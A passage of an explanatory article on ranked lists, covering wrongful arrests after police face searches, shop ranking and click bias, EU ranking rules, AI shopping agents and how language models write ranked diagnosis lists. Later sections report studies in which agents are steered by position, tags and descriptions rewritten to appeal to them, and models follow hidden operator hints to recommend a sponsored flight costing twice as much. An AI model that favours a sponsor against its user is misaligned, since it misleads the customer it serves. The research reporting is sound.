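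Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. An innocent suspect whose name came from an anonymous call looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and the witness picks him 10 per cent of the time. A pick then has a strength of 6. If the witness picks an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time, the strength is only 1.5, and the line-up adds almost nothing to the evidence.

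A second witness does not solve the problem, since the same resemblance can mislead both. Having the pictures shown by an officer who doesn't know which one is the suspect doesn't solve it either, because the candidate will still look more like the culprit than the fillers do. Police could choose fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the candidate does, perhaps from lower down the same candidate list, but this would also make the line-up harder for witnesses when the candidate really is the culprit.

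### Four people who went to jail or faced charges

The cases of four Americans show which checks police made after a face search and which they left out.

In June 2021, police in three Maryland counties accused Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident who had never been to Maryland, of impersonating account holders at bank branches there and withdrawing thousands of dollars. According to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology*, which summarises an ACLU report of April 2026, the banks had sent a picture of the culprit to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name and photo. The detective who applied for the arrest warrant claimed to have confirmed the match by comparing the culprit's picture with an older photo of her. The ACLU says that police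 did no further research. Williams spent six months in jail and was released in December 2021.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota when US marshals arrested her for a bank fraud committed in Fargo. A face search had linked her to surveillance video of a woman who used a fake military ID. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge appears to have relied on the match and on comparisons with her driving licence photo and social media accounts. These comparisons also depended on her face. Bank records that her lawyer later requested showed she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

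Lipps spent four months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she was released on Christmas Eve 2025. Accounts of her total time in jail range from four months to six, though it must have been longer than four. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives it as nearly six. She lost her house, her car and her dog. Fargo's police chief said that investigators try to be thorough but that "the system isn't perfect". Prosecutors had also reviewed the case and agreed with his officers that there was enough evidence to charge her. The court dismissed the charges, but prosecutors can bring them again.

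In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a grocery store car park and learned that it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". As with Baker's score of 85, this does not mean an 85 per cent chance that the match is right. Richardson lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale.

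The only other step Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the buyer and his brother. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result. The sheriff's office replied that its officers use every available resource and that it is incorrect to assume the face search was decisive, but it did not say what other evidence had pointed to Richardson.

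The ACLU brought the Florida lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon. Police in Jacksonville Beach were investigating an attempted child abduction, and an investigator from the same sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition software. The software returned Dillon, who lived and worked 300 miles away, and officers arrested and charged him. Sheriff T.K. Waters said of Dillon's case that he would reject a face match as probable cause: "There better be a lot more that goes along with that".

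In all four cases, the suspect lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the scene. Criminals travel, so distance does not prove innocence, but it is a reason to check where the person was at the time of the crime before making an arrest. Bank records and time cards, which an investigator can ordinarily obtain, later showed where Lipps and Richardson had been.

The published accounts do not show whether the software returned one candidate or a list in any of these cases. Police in Maryland received only Williams's name, but the person who ran the search may have seen other candidates and left them out. If the software did return lists, an officer could have followed the federal advice to review the top candidates and still chosen the same innocent person, because that advice covers only comparing faces.

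In April 2026, the ACLU counted 14 wrongful arrests since 2019 that followed face searches, and by June it counted at least 15. These counts include only cases that became public. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody has counted the wrong candidates whom reviewers rejected, or the people who were arrested and never learned that a face search had led police to them.

### Do police follow the rule?

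Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people often cannot do the checking that human oversight policies require of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. Carragher and Hancock's results support his first point. The British dispute over thresholds is a fair example of the second, because officials responded to concerns about wrong candidates by pointing to reviewers whose accuracy the National Physical Laboratory had not tested.

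Police reply that trained review works when officers follow the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists partly agrees, and blames the wrongful arrests on both the software and people who failed to follow effective procedures. The police reply is convincing about corroboration, which would probably have cleared Lipps and Richardson in a day. It is less convincing about comparing faces, because ordinary staff in the passport test did no better than students. Police also assume that officers know the procedure.

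Many reviewers in Britain do not catch wrong matches. HMICFRS reported weaknesses in corroboration in November 2026, and LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Biometric Update reports that the less experienced investigators, who were least sure of the rule, are more likely to request a search, so the people who most need the training use the results most.

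The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database, about 13 per cent of those eligible. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update also reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Most existing training is for the operators who run the searches, and the investigators who receive the results get less. An operator may therefore correctly report a candidate as a possible match to an investigator who then treats it as an identification.

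Big Brother Watch names Alvi Choudhury as one person wrongly arrested after a face search. British police held him for nine hours. The inspectors recommended that the College of Policing review the training for database users and add guidance on face searches to the national training for investigators.

Detroit has restricted face searches more than most cities. Police there arrested Robert Williams and Michael Oliver after misidentifications in 2019, the year the department adopted its first policy on face searches. The rules allow searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, forbid using the technology to watch protests, and do not let officers arrest anyone based on a match alone. Despite the policy, police made a third such arrest in 2023, when they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking.

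All three sued, and a settlement in 2024 led the department to change its policy and procedures again. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026) gives the number of searches in several years:

| Year | Face searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The new rules are probably not the only cause of the decline, because the number of searches was already falling before the settlement and the lawsuits may have made officers cautious. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, welcomed the decline and wants police to keep face searches as a last resort. All the requests in 2025 were for Black men. Only one of the nine searches produced an investigative lead. In the other eight, either the software returned no candidates or the police decided that none was worth pursuing.

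## How does ranking steer what shoppers see and choose?

Unlike a police reviewer, who ought to compare every candidate with the probe image, a shopper has no duty to look at every product. She usually starts at the top of the page and stops when she finds something she wants or loses patience. The rank the shop gives a product therefore affects whether she sees it at all.

### What goes into the order

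A recommender system is software that selects and orders products for a shopper. Like Shopify's search, it works in stages. A later stage can move a product up or down but cannot bring back one that an earlier stage dropped.

A product's score usually starts with predicted interest, such as the chance that this shopper will buy the product. The shop may also count its margin, which is what it keeps from a sale, and any fee that a seller pays for a better place. Suppose a shop orders three grinders by the money it expects to make each time it shows one:

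expected income = chance of purchase × margin + chance of click × advertising fee per click

With invented numbers, the result is:

| Grinder | Chance of purchase | Income from sales | Income from advertising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.05 × $4 = $0.20 | None | $0.20 |
| B | 3% | 0.03 × $10 = $0.30 | None | $0.30 |
| C | 2% | 0.02 × $5 = $0.10 | 0.10 × $2.50 = $0.25 | $0.35 |

Ranking by shoppers' interest alone gives the order A, B, C. Adding income from sales moves B to first place, and adding the advertising fee then moves C from last place to first. The final order, C, B, A, is the reverse of what shoppers would prefer, but the page looks equally normal under all three rankings.

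Paid placement can still be good for shoppers. A new seller may have an excellent grinder that ranks low only because nobody has bought it yet, and a fee is one way to get it noticed. Many shops sell particular places on the page instead of adding the fee to the score. A "Sponsored" label shows that the seller paid, but not where the product would have ranked otherwise.

Ranking systems account for variety late because it depends on which other products are on the page. Maximal marginal relevance, for example, lowers the score of a product that closely resembles one already chosen for the page.

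### Seen first, then clicked

Shops learn what people want largely from what they click on. But a shopper can't click on a product she hasn't seen, and she is more likely to see those near the top. A simple model separates the two steps:

chance of a click = chance of being seen × appeal once seen

Appeal here means the share of people who click on a product after seeing it. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), which compares ways of learning a ranking from users' behaviour, uses "propensity" to mean the chance that an item is seen.

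Suppose a steel grinder stands in a place that 70 per cent of shoppers see, and 14 per cent of all shoppers click on it. A ceramic grinder stands further down, where only 10 per cent see it, and 4 per cent click on it. Their appeal is

steel: 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 0.20

ceramic: 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.40

The ceramic grinder is twice as appealing, yet the steel one gets three and a half times as many clicks. If the shop swapped their positions, 28 per cent of shoppers would click the ceramic grinder and 2 per cent would click the steel one. Together they would get 30 clicks per 100 shoppers instead of 18.

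### How raw clicks keep the wrong product on top

A system that trains on raw clicks will not make this swap. It infers that shoppers prefer steel by 14 to 4 and leaves the steel grinder on top. The next shoppers see the same order and produce the same clicks, which seem to confirm the ranking. Data from a million shoppers would not correct the error, because it would only measure more precisely how often shoppers click each grinder in its current position.

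The usual correction is to give each click a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a shopper saw the product. For 1,000 shoppers, the calculation is:

| | Steel | Ceramic |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 140 | 40 |
| Weight of each click | 1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.43 | 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 |
| Weighted clicks | 200 | 400 |

The weighted numbers estimate how many clicks each grinder would get if all 1,000 shoppers saw it. The ceramic grinder now comes first. Joachims and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built such weights into a standard method for learning a ranking. They report that the resulting method still worked well when the clicks were noisy and the model of behaviour was not quite right.

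The correction also magnifies random error. The ceramic grinder received only 40 clicks, and giving each a weight of 10 multiplies any chance variation in that count by 10. The typical random error is about 16 weighted clicks for the steel grinder and 62 for the ceramic one. With 1,000 shoppers, the difference between the grinders is still clear. With 100, the ceramic grinder would get about four clicks, and two more or fewer would change its estimate by half.

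Setting the weights also requires knowing what share of shoppers see each place. If 20 per cent of shoppers really saw the ceramic grinder, its appeal would be 0.20, the same as the steel one's. A shop can measure these shares by showing the same product in different places. In the example, the steel grinder gets 14 per cent in the upper place and 2 per cent in the lower one, so seven times as many people must see the upper place. During the test, though, some shoppers get a page that the shop believes is worse.

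Weighting clicks cannot help a product that nobody sees, because it has no clicks to weight. The Shopify researchers had this problem when their new system suggested products that no buyer had ever seen.

### What happens when researchers change the order

Ordinary click records can't show how much the order of results affects what people click, because a search engine puts its best results first. People may click the top result because it is at the top or because it is good. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by changing the order.

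In the mid-2000s, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University tested how the order of Google results affects where people look and what they click. They used an eye tracker to record where students looked on the page. Some students saw the normal order, some saw the first two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more, even when the two had been swapped.

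The simple model cannot explain this behaviour, since the students had seen both results. They apparently trusted the search engine's order and took a high rank as a sign of quality. If shoppers do the same, a higher rank makes a product more appealing, and adjusting clicks for the chance that shoppers saw each product will still give products at the top too much credit.

In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) studied people searching for hotels on the travel site Expedia. Some saw hotels in Expedia's usual order and others saw them in a random order. In the random order, a good hotel was as likely to be at the bottom as at the top, so any advantage for the top hotels had to come from their position. Ursu also checked that the two groups did not visit the site at different times of day, since business travellers might search in the evening and book more often.

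A high rank made people more likely to look at a hotel, but INFORMS's *Do we really buy those ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online?* (2018), a summary of the research from the journal's publisher, states that it did not necessarily affect purchases directly. Rank can still affect bookings indirectly, by changing how many people open a hotel's page. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people open the page when the hotel ranks first, 20 do when it ranks twentieth, and one in ten of those who open it books. The hotel then gets ten bookings in first place and two in twentieth, even though its rank doesn't influence anyone who has opened the page.

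The hotel results fit the simple model better than the search results do. This may be because a hotel page shows people a price, photographs and reviews, while a student choosing a link sees only a title and a few lines of text. A shop that wants customers to rely less on rank could therefore show them more about each product before they click.

### Does a longer list put people off?

More time and longer lists may not help shoppers who miss good products far down the list, because choosing from many good options can itself be unpleasant. Psychologists call this choice overload. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) cites the psychologist Barry Schwartz's phrase "tyranny of choice" for the finding that people with too many options tend to pick none.

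Dirk Bollen and colleagues gave people shorter or longer lists of recommended films and asked how attractive the films were, how hard it was to choose and how satisfied they were with their choice. A longer list of good films was more attractive but harder to choose from. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people were about as satisfied with their choice from a long list as from a short one.

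How hard it is to choose also depends on how similar the options are. A shopper comparing twenty nearly identical electric grinders has to weigh tiny differences, but can easily tell a hand grinder from an electric one. In *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*, Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) made lists more or less varied while keeping their overall attractiveness the same. The results suggest that people find it easier to choose from varied lists.

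Dividing recommendations into several short rows with headings, as many streaming services and shops do, might help too. In *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces*, Starke, Sedkowska and colleagues gave 150 people recipes in a single list, a grid or several lists. They did not find the differences in choice difficulty and satisfaction that earlier studies had reported between grids and multiple lists.

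These results give little support for a general rule such as "never show more than ten". They also may not apply to somebody choosing a mortgage, because people enjoy browsing films and recipes, and a bad choice of either does little harm.

### What a shopper can and cannot check

A shopper can review the alternatives on the page. For many purchases this is enough, because she knows what she wants and can tell whether a product offers it.

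A shopper looking for a grinder can't compare the products on the page with those the system left out. Sorting by price won't show her the cheapest suitable grinder if the search has already discarded it. She also can't see why one product ranks above another. If a grinder is listed first because its seller paid a fee, she might assume it's there because other buyers liked it.

Two shoppers with different browsing histories may see results in different orders, and comparing pages may not show them why. Sellers have the same problem. Robert Gomez, who sold grinders on Amazon, could see that Amazon's own grinders ranked above his, but not how much of their lead came from sales, ratings or their brand.

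### The European Union's rules on ranking

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users some of this information. The Act counts the order of search results as a recommendation, so the rule covers a marketplace's search page as well as a row headed "You may also like". Online platforms include marketplaces where other sellers list goods, but not shops that sell only their own stock. Small companies are exempt.

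Under Article 27, a platform must state in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters that determine what its system recommends. It must list at least the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the page where the ranked items appear. Article 26 requires platforms to label advertisements and say who paid for them.

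Article 38 further requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's preferences or behaviour.

The shop with three grinders could comply with Article 27 by saying that it considers likely purchases, its own earnings and advertising fees when ranking products, and explaining why each matters. A shopper would still not learn that grinder C would be last without its fee. Article 38 would require the shop to offer an order that ignores her browsing history, but this order could still favour products with high margins. Neither article requires the shop to tell her why a particular product ranks where it does or to list what the system left out.

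The European Commission enforces the rules for the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. In June 2025 it made promises by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender systems. In February 2026 it opened formal proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein, partly to examine whether Shein properly discloses the main parameters of its recommender systems and offers an easily accessible option without profiling. Opening proceedings does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

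To avoid the stricter duties, Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its classification as a very large platform or, failing that, to release it from duties that included Article 38. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

Users' groups can also sue in national courts. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram direct access to a feed without profiling, and to keep that setting when they return to the app. An online shop could likewise leave shoppers with an option of little value if its software kept switching the option off.

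### When an AI agent chooses from the list

Some shoppers now leave the search to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can read web pages, compare products and place an order. An agent does not get tired and can read a hundred descriptions in the time a person needs for one, so one might expect it to ignore rank.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags at random to measure the effect of each factor separately.

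A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner. Moving it to the second or third place in the top row made that rate about five times as high, while moving it to the top left corner gave only half the increase. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first would let a seller roughly double the price without losing sales, compared with a rise of only about 17 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A shop would therefore need to know which model is processing the page to put its best product in the best place.

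The table gives the effect of other changes on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The percentages come from a model in which each feature multiplies the odds that an agent will choose the product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag has a coefficient of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The tag therefore raises a 10 per cent chance of being chosen (odds of 1 to 9) to 24.3 per cent (odds of about 2.9 to 9).

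A "Sponsored" tag makes the agents less likely to choose a product, but an advertiser usually pays for a better position as well. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the top row helps a product far more than the tag hurts it, so paying for the top row could still bring a seller many more sales. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out. The shop's own "Overall Pick" tag offsets a price rise of 92 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 65 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 138 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a shop that awards it for commercial reasons could steer all three agents.

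The researchers then replaced the web page with a plain text list of products. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favoured the product in first place, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the one in third. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the bias in either format. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained.

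Sellers can exploit such habits without changing their products. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, and told it not to invent features. This made no significant difference in three quarters of the tests, but the gains in the rest were large. One phone cover's share of purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points.

### Taking the first offer

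An agent may also negotiate with sellers instead of reading a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The order has value to the customer only if it includes everything she asked for.

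In one experiment, a search returned a list of three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each one about equally often. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third on the list 57 per cent of the time in searches for restaurants and 67 per cent in searches for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Across all the models, agents took the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely took the third. In the test with the most evenly spread choices, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. This does the customer no harm when the offers are equally good, but if agents behave the same way when offers differ, a business gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

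A person who receives three offers by email can read them all before deciding. These agents could also have waited, but they generally did not. This resembles position bias, except that it depends on when an offer arrives instead of where it appears in a list, so re-sorting the search results would not correct it.

The agents also did worse with longer lists. Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100 and measured customers' gain, the value of their orders minus the price. The gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of a better result.

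Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many results they had. The researchers suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses. Those businesses' offers may arrive first, and the agents then accept them. This looks like choice overload in people, but it happens because the agent stops before it has seen the better offer, not because it is unhappy about having to choose.

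### Are newer agents less sensitive to rank?

The agents in these experiments use models from 2025 or earlier, and later tests have had mixed results. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with records of human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did. They were less likely to inspect lower-ranked products, but this effect was smaller than in people. Unlike people, they were most likely to skip products in the middle of the list.

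Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran with little reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates before it answers. With more effort, every model that had neglected items in the middle of the list did so less. But more effort costs more money, so a company that offers free shopping advice has a reason to keep it low. Two customers using the same model could get differently biased choices because one of them pays for a higher setting.

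Model size also seems to matter. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tested models as travel assistants and found that smaller ones tended to take the first option whatever it offered. The bias was much weaker in larger models but still measurable. Models can also disagree when none of them is following the order. In an example from *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, researchers showed models the same two hotels in both orders. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper three-star hotel each time, while some small models chose the more expensive four-star one each time.

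In a poster that includes more recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the team that built the imitation shop, report that the effect of position still differs from model to model. They also found that updating a model can greatly change which products it buys, so sellers and customers may learn little about this year's version from a test of last year's.

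*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that simple cues on the page dominate agents' choices when price and ratings give no reason to prefer one product. Most agents in these experiments decided quickly instead of scrolling for more information. This does little harm if two grinders are equally good, but the customer may get the wrong one if they differ in something the agent would have found further down the page, such as noise or the cost of spare parts.

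### Asking the agent for the alternatives

A shopper who uses an AI agent may never see the ranked list. The agent recommends one product or buys it for her, and she can judge only whether she likes it. The company behind the agent may have its own interest in what she buys, as a shop does.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, studied this problem by repeating an earlier experiment with flights. The operator's instructions to a language model, hidden from the customer, mildly hinted that it should favour a sponsor. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten models that anyone can download and run recommended it 46.9 per cent of the time on average, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so 53 per cent of the time.

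The problem almost disappeared when the customer added one sentence asking for a neutral comparison table. The rate fell to 1 per cent for the ten models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. Maier and colleagues found three hidden errors in their own testing software, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. The exact percentages therefore need some caution, but the drop is very large.

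The table shows her the alternatives again, so she can see that the sponsored flight costs twice as much. But the agent still chooses which flights to include, and she won't see a cheaper one it leaves out, just as she won't see a grinder on a page she never opens.

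## What changes when a language model writes the list?

Face searches and online shops rank items that already exist in a database. A chatbot such as ChatGPT may write a numbered list without drawing on such a database. It uses a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for each possible next token and picking one. A doctor who asks it for ten possible diagnoses gets a list that looks ranked, even if no program scored and sorted a set of diseases to produce it.

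The first entry becomes part of the input for the second, so the chance of a particular list is

P(first entry) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

When a language model writes the list, a different first entry can change all the others. If the model happens to start with ringworm, another fungal infection may become more probable as the second entry. In a face search, by contrast, Evans scores 0.81 whether or not Baker is on the list.

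*Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard on 104 complex medical cases and found that their lists contained related diseases. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 diagnoses per case came from the same chapter of the international disease classification, but only 1.2 to 1.4 came from the chapter containing the correct diagnosis. This doesn't prove that the first diagnosis influenced the rest, since a patient's symptoms may all point to one part of the body. The lists also changed from one request to the next, with an average of only 2.3 or 2.4 diagnoses per case staying the same.

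A generated list is usually as long as the request specifies. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google asked their medical model, AMIE, for the ten most likely diagnoses and told it to cover "many unique possibilities". Their example list includes Sézary syndrome, mycosis fungoides and, further down, unspecified cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The first two are types of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, so the list contains fewer than ten separate possibilities. A doctor who wants an eleventh candidate has to ask again, and the new list may have a different top ten.

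### Three ways to get several answers

Suppose a model has to name the cause of a rash. The first word of its answer is "psoriasis" with probability 0.36, "tinea" with 0.25, "ringworm" with 0.23 and "eczema" with 0.16 (these numbers are invented). After "tinea", the next word is "corporis" with probability 0.88 and "versicolor" with 0.12. Tinea corporis is the medical name for ringworm, and tinea versicolor is a different disease.

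Beam search looks for the most probable sequences of words. If it is limited to three sequences, it keeps "psoriasis", "tinea" and "ringworm" after the first word and drops "eczema". It then extends "tinea" to "tinea corporis", which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22. Two of its three answers, "tinea corporis" and "ringworm", are names for the same disease.

Repeated sampling generates many separate answers and counts them. Of 100 answers, about 23 would be "ringworm" and 22 "tinea corporis". Someone who knows these are the same disease would add the two counts to get about 45, which puts ringworm first.

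A user can also ask for a list with probabilities, and the model might write "eczema 60%, psoriasis 25%, ringworm 15%". The model generates these percentages as text, like the rest of the answer, and the software doesn't take them from the token probabilities.

| Place | Beam search | 100 samples, counted by disease | Written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Psoriasis (0.36) | Ringworm (45) | Eczema (60%) |
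| 2 | Ringworm (0.23) | Psoriasis (36) | Psoriasis (25%) |
| 3 | Tinea corporis (0.22) | Eczema (16) | Ringworm (15%) |

The written list can differ this much because a request for a list is a different input from a request for one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, measured the effect in a small model they had trained to give a single diagnosis. The model's diagnosis was correct 50 per cent of the time when they asked for one, but its first diagnosis was correct only 42 per cent of the time when they asked for three.

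Sampling needs many answers to be reliable, and each one costs money. With only three samples in the rash example, ringworm would win a majority about 43 per cent of the time and psoriasis about 30 per cent. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* used a majority vote over three runs of GPT-5.1 to assess simulated psychiatric interviews. The majority votes had an accuracy of 0.72, which put the model at the 64th percentile of 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. A reviewer needs to see the vote count as well as the winning answer, because the answer is the same whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

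Beam search requires the model's token probabilities, which chatbot users don't see. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these probabilities are not interchangeable with the percentages a model writes. Either can be accurate when the other is not.

### Do the percentages and the order track correctness?

Researchers often test stated percentages with a measure called expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence, of which 35 are right, and another 50 with 60 per cent confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 10 points.

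Models tend to overstate their confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100 per cent, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the error in stated confidence. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four candidates instead of one, this error fell on two sets of questions but rose on a third.

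Asking for several candidates may help because the model has to divide the probability among them. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes a version in which the probabilities must add up to 1 and the list for an open question includes "None of the above". That last entry is a useful reminder to reviewers that the right answer may be missing.

A calibration error of zero doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that gives the same confidence for every answer. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and always gives 70 per cent, its calibration is perfect, but its percentages can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

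A reader also can't rely on a model to report that it has ordered a list badly. In *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026), models sorted search results and then scored the quality of their own sorted lists. Most of the scores were above 0.8, far too high for the actual quality of the lists, and larger models' scores were not much more accurate.

Verbal estimates of probability are no more reliable than numerical ones, although the order of the expressions is more reliable than the probabilities they imply. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models put expressions such as "unlikely" in much the same order as people do but attach higher probabilities to them. *IDEA* (2026) compared 7,680 pairs of situations in which one situation had all the other's favourable factors and more. The models' wording put the two in the right order in 87.6 per cent of the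 pairs. An error rate of about one in eight is high for comparisons that should have been easy.

Diagnosis lists allow a more direct check. If their order meant nothing, a correct diagnosis would be equally likely to stand at any rank. In a list of three, it would come first a third of the time. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, tested GPT-4 on 75 hospital cases, and *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* used 324 quiz cases. The table adds AMIE's results and shows how often the diagnosis came first when it was on the list at all:

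| Model | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis on the list | Share of these ranked first | Share expected from a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, top ten | 29% | 59% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4, top three | 22% | 42% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, top three | 41% | 49% | 83% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus, top three | 54% | 62% | 87% | 33% |

The order is informative, and a doctor should generally consider the first entry first. But all four models left the right diagnosis off many of their lists, and a doctor can't tell from the order which lists those are.

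### How training narrows the answers

Companies train chatbots partly by asking people to compare two answers, then making answers like the preferred one more probable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour the answer the model was more likely to give before this training, even when both are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias.

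Suppose that a model gives three acceptable answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the training in effect squares each one and rescales them to sum to 1. They become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The third answer appears about half as often as before, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. Someone who sampled this model 100 times and counted the answers would partly be measuring the raters' preference for familiar ones.

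Researchers call extreme narrowing of this kind mode collapse, and it isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that training on example answers, without ratings, can leave a model with too little variety or too much.

In 2025, Zhang and others (not the team that tested image labels) proposed verbalized sampling, a method meant to recover the variety without further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, instead of asking for a single joke and getting the most typical one.

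The stated probabilities may contribute little to the result. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6 per cent. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent. Asking for a long list seems to be enough to get variety.

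Puri and colleagues changed the training itself. Their model writes three diagnoses with a confidence for each, and its reward is

number of correct diagnoses − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. In one of their examples, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. If only pneumonia is correct, the reward is

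1 − (0.40² + 0.70² + 0.30²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.75

With confidences of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the score would have been only about 0.43. The formula therefore lowers the score when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, even if the right one is also on its list.

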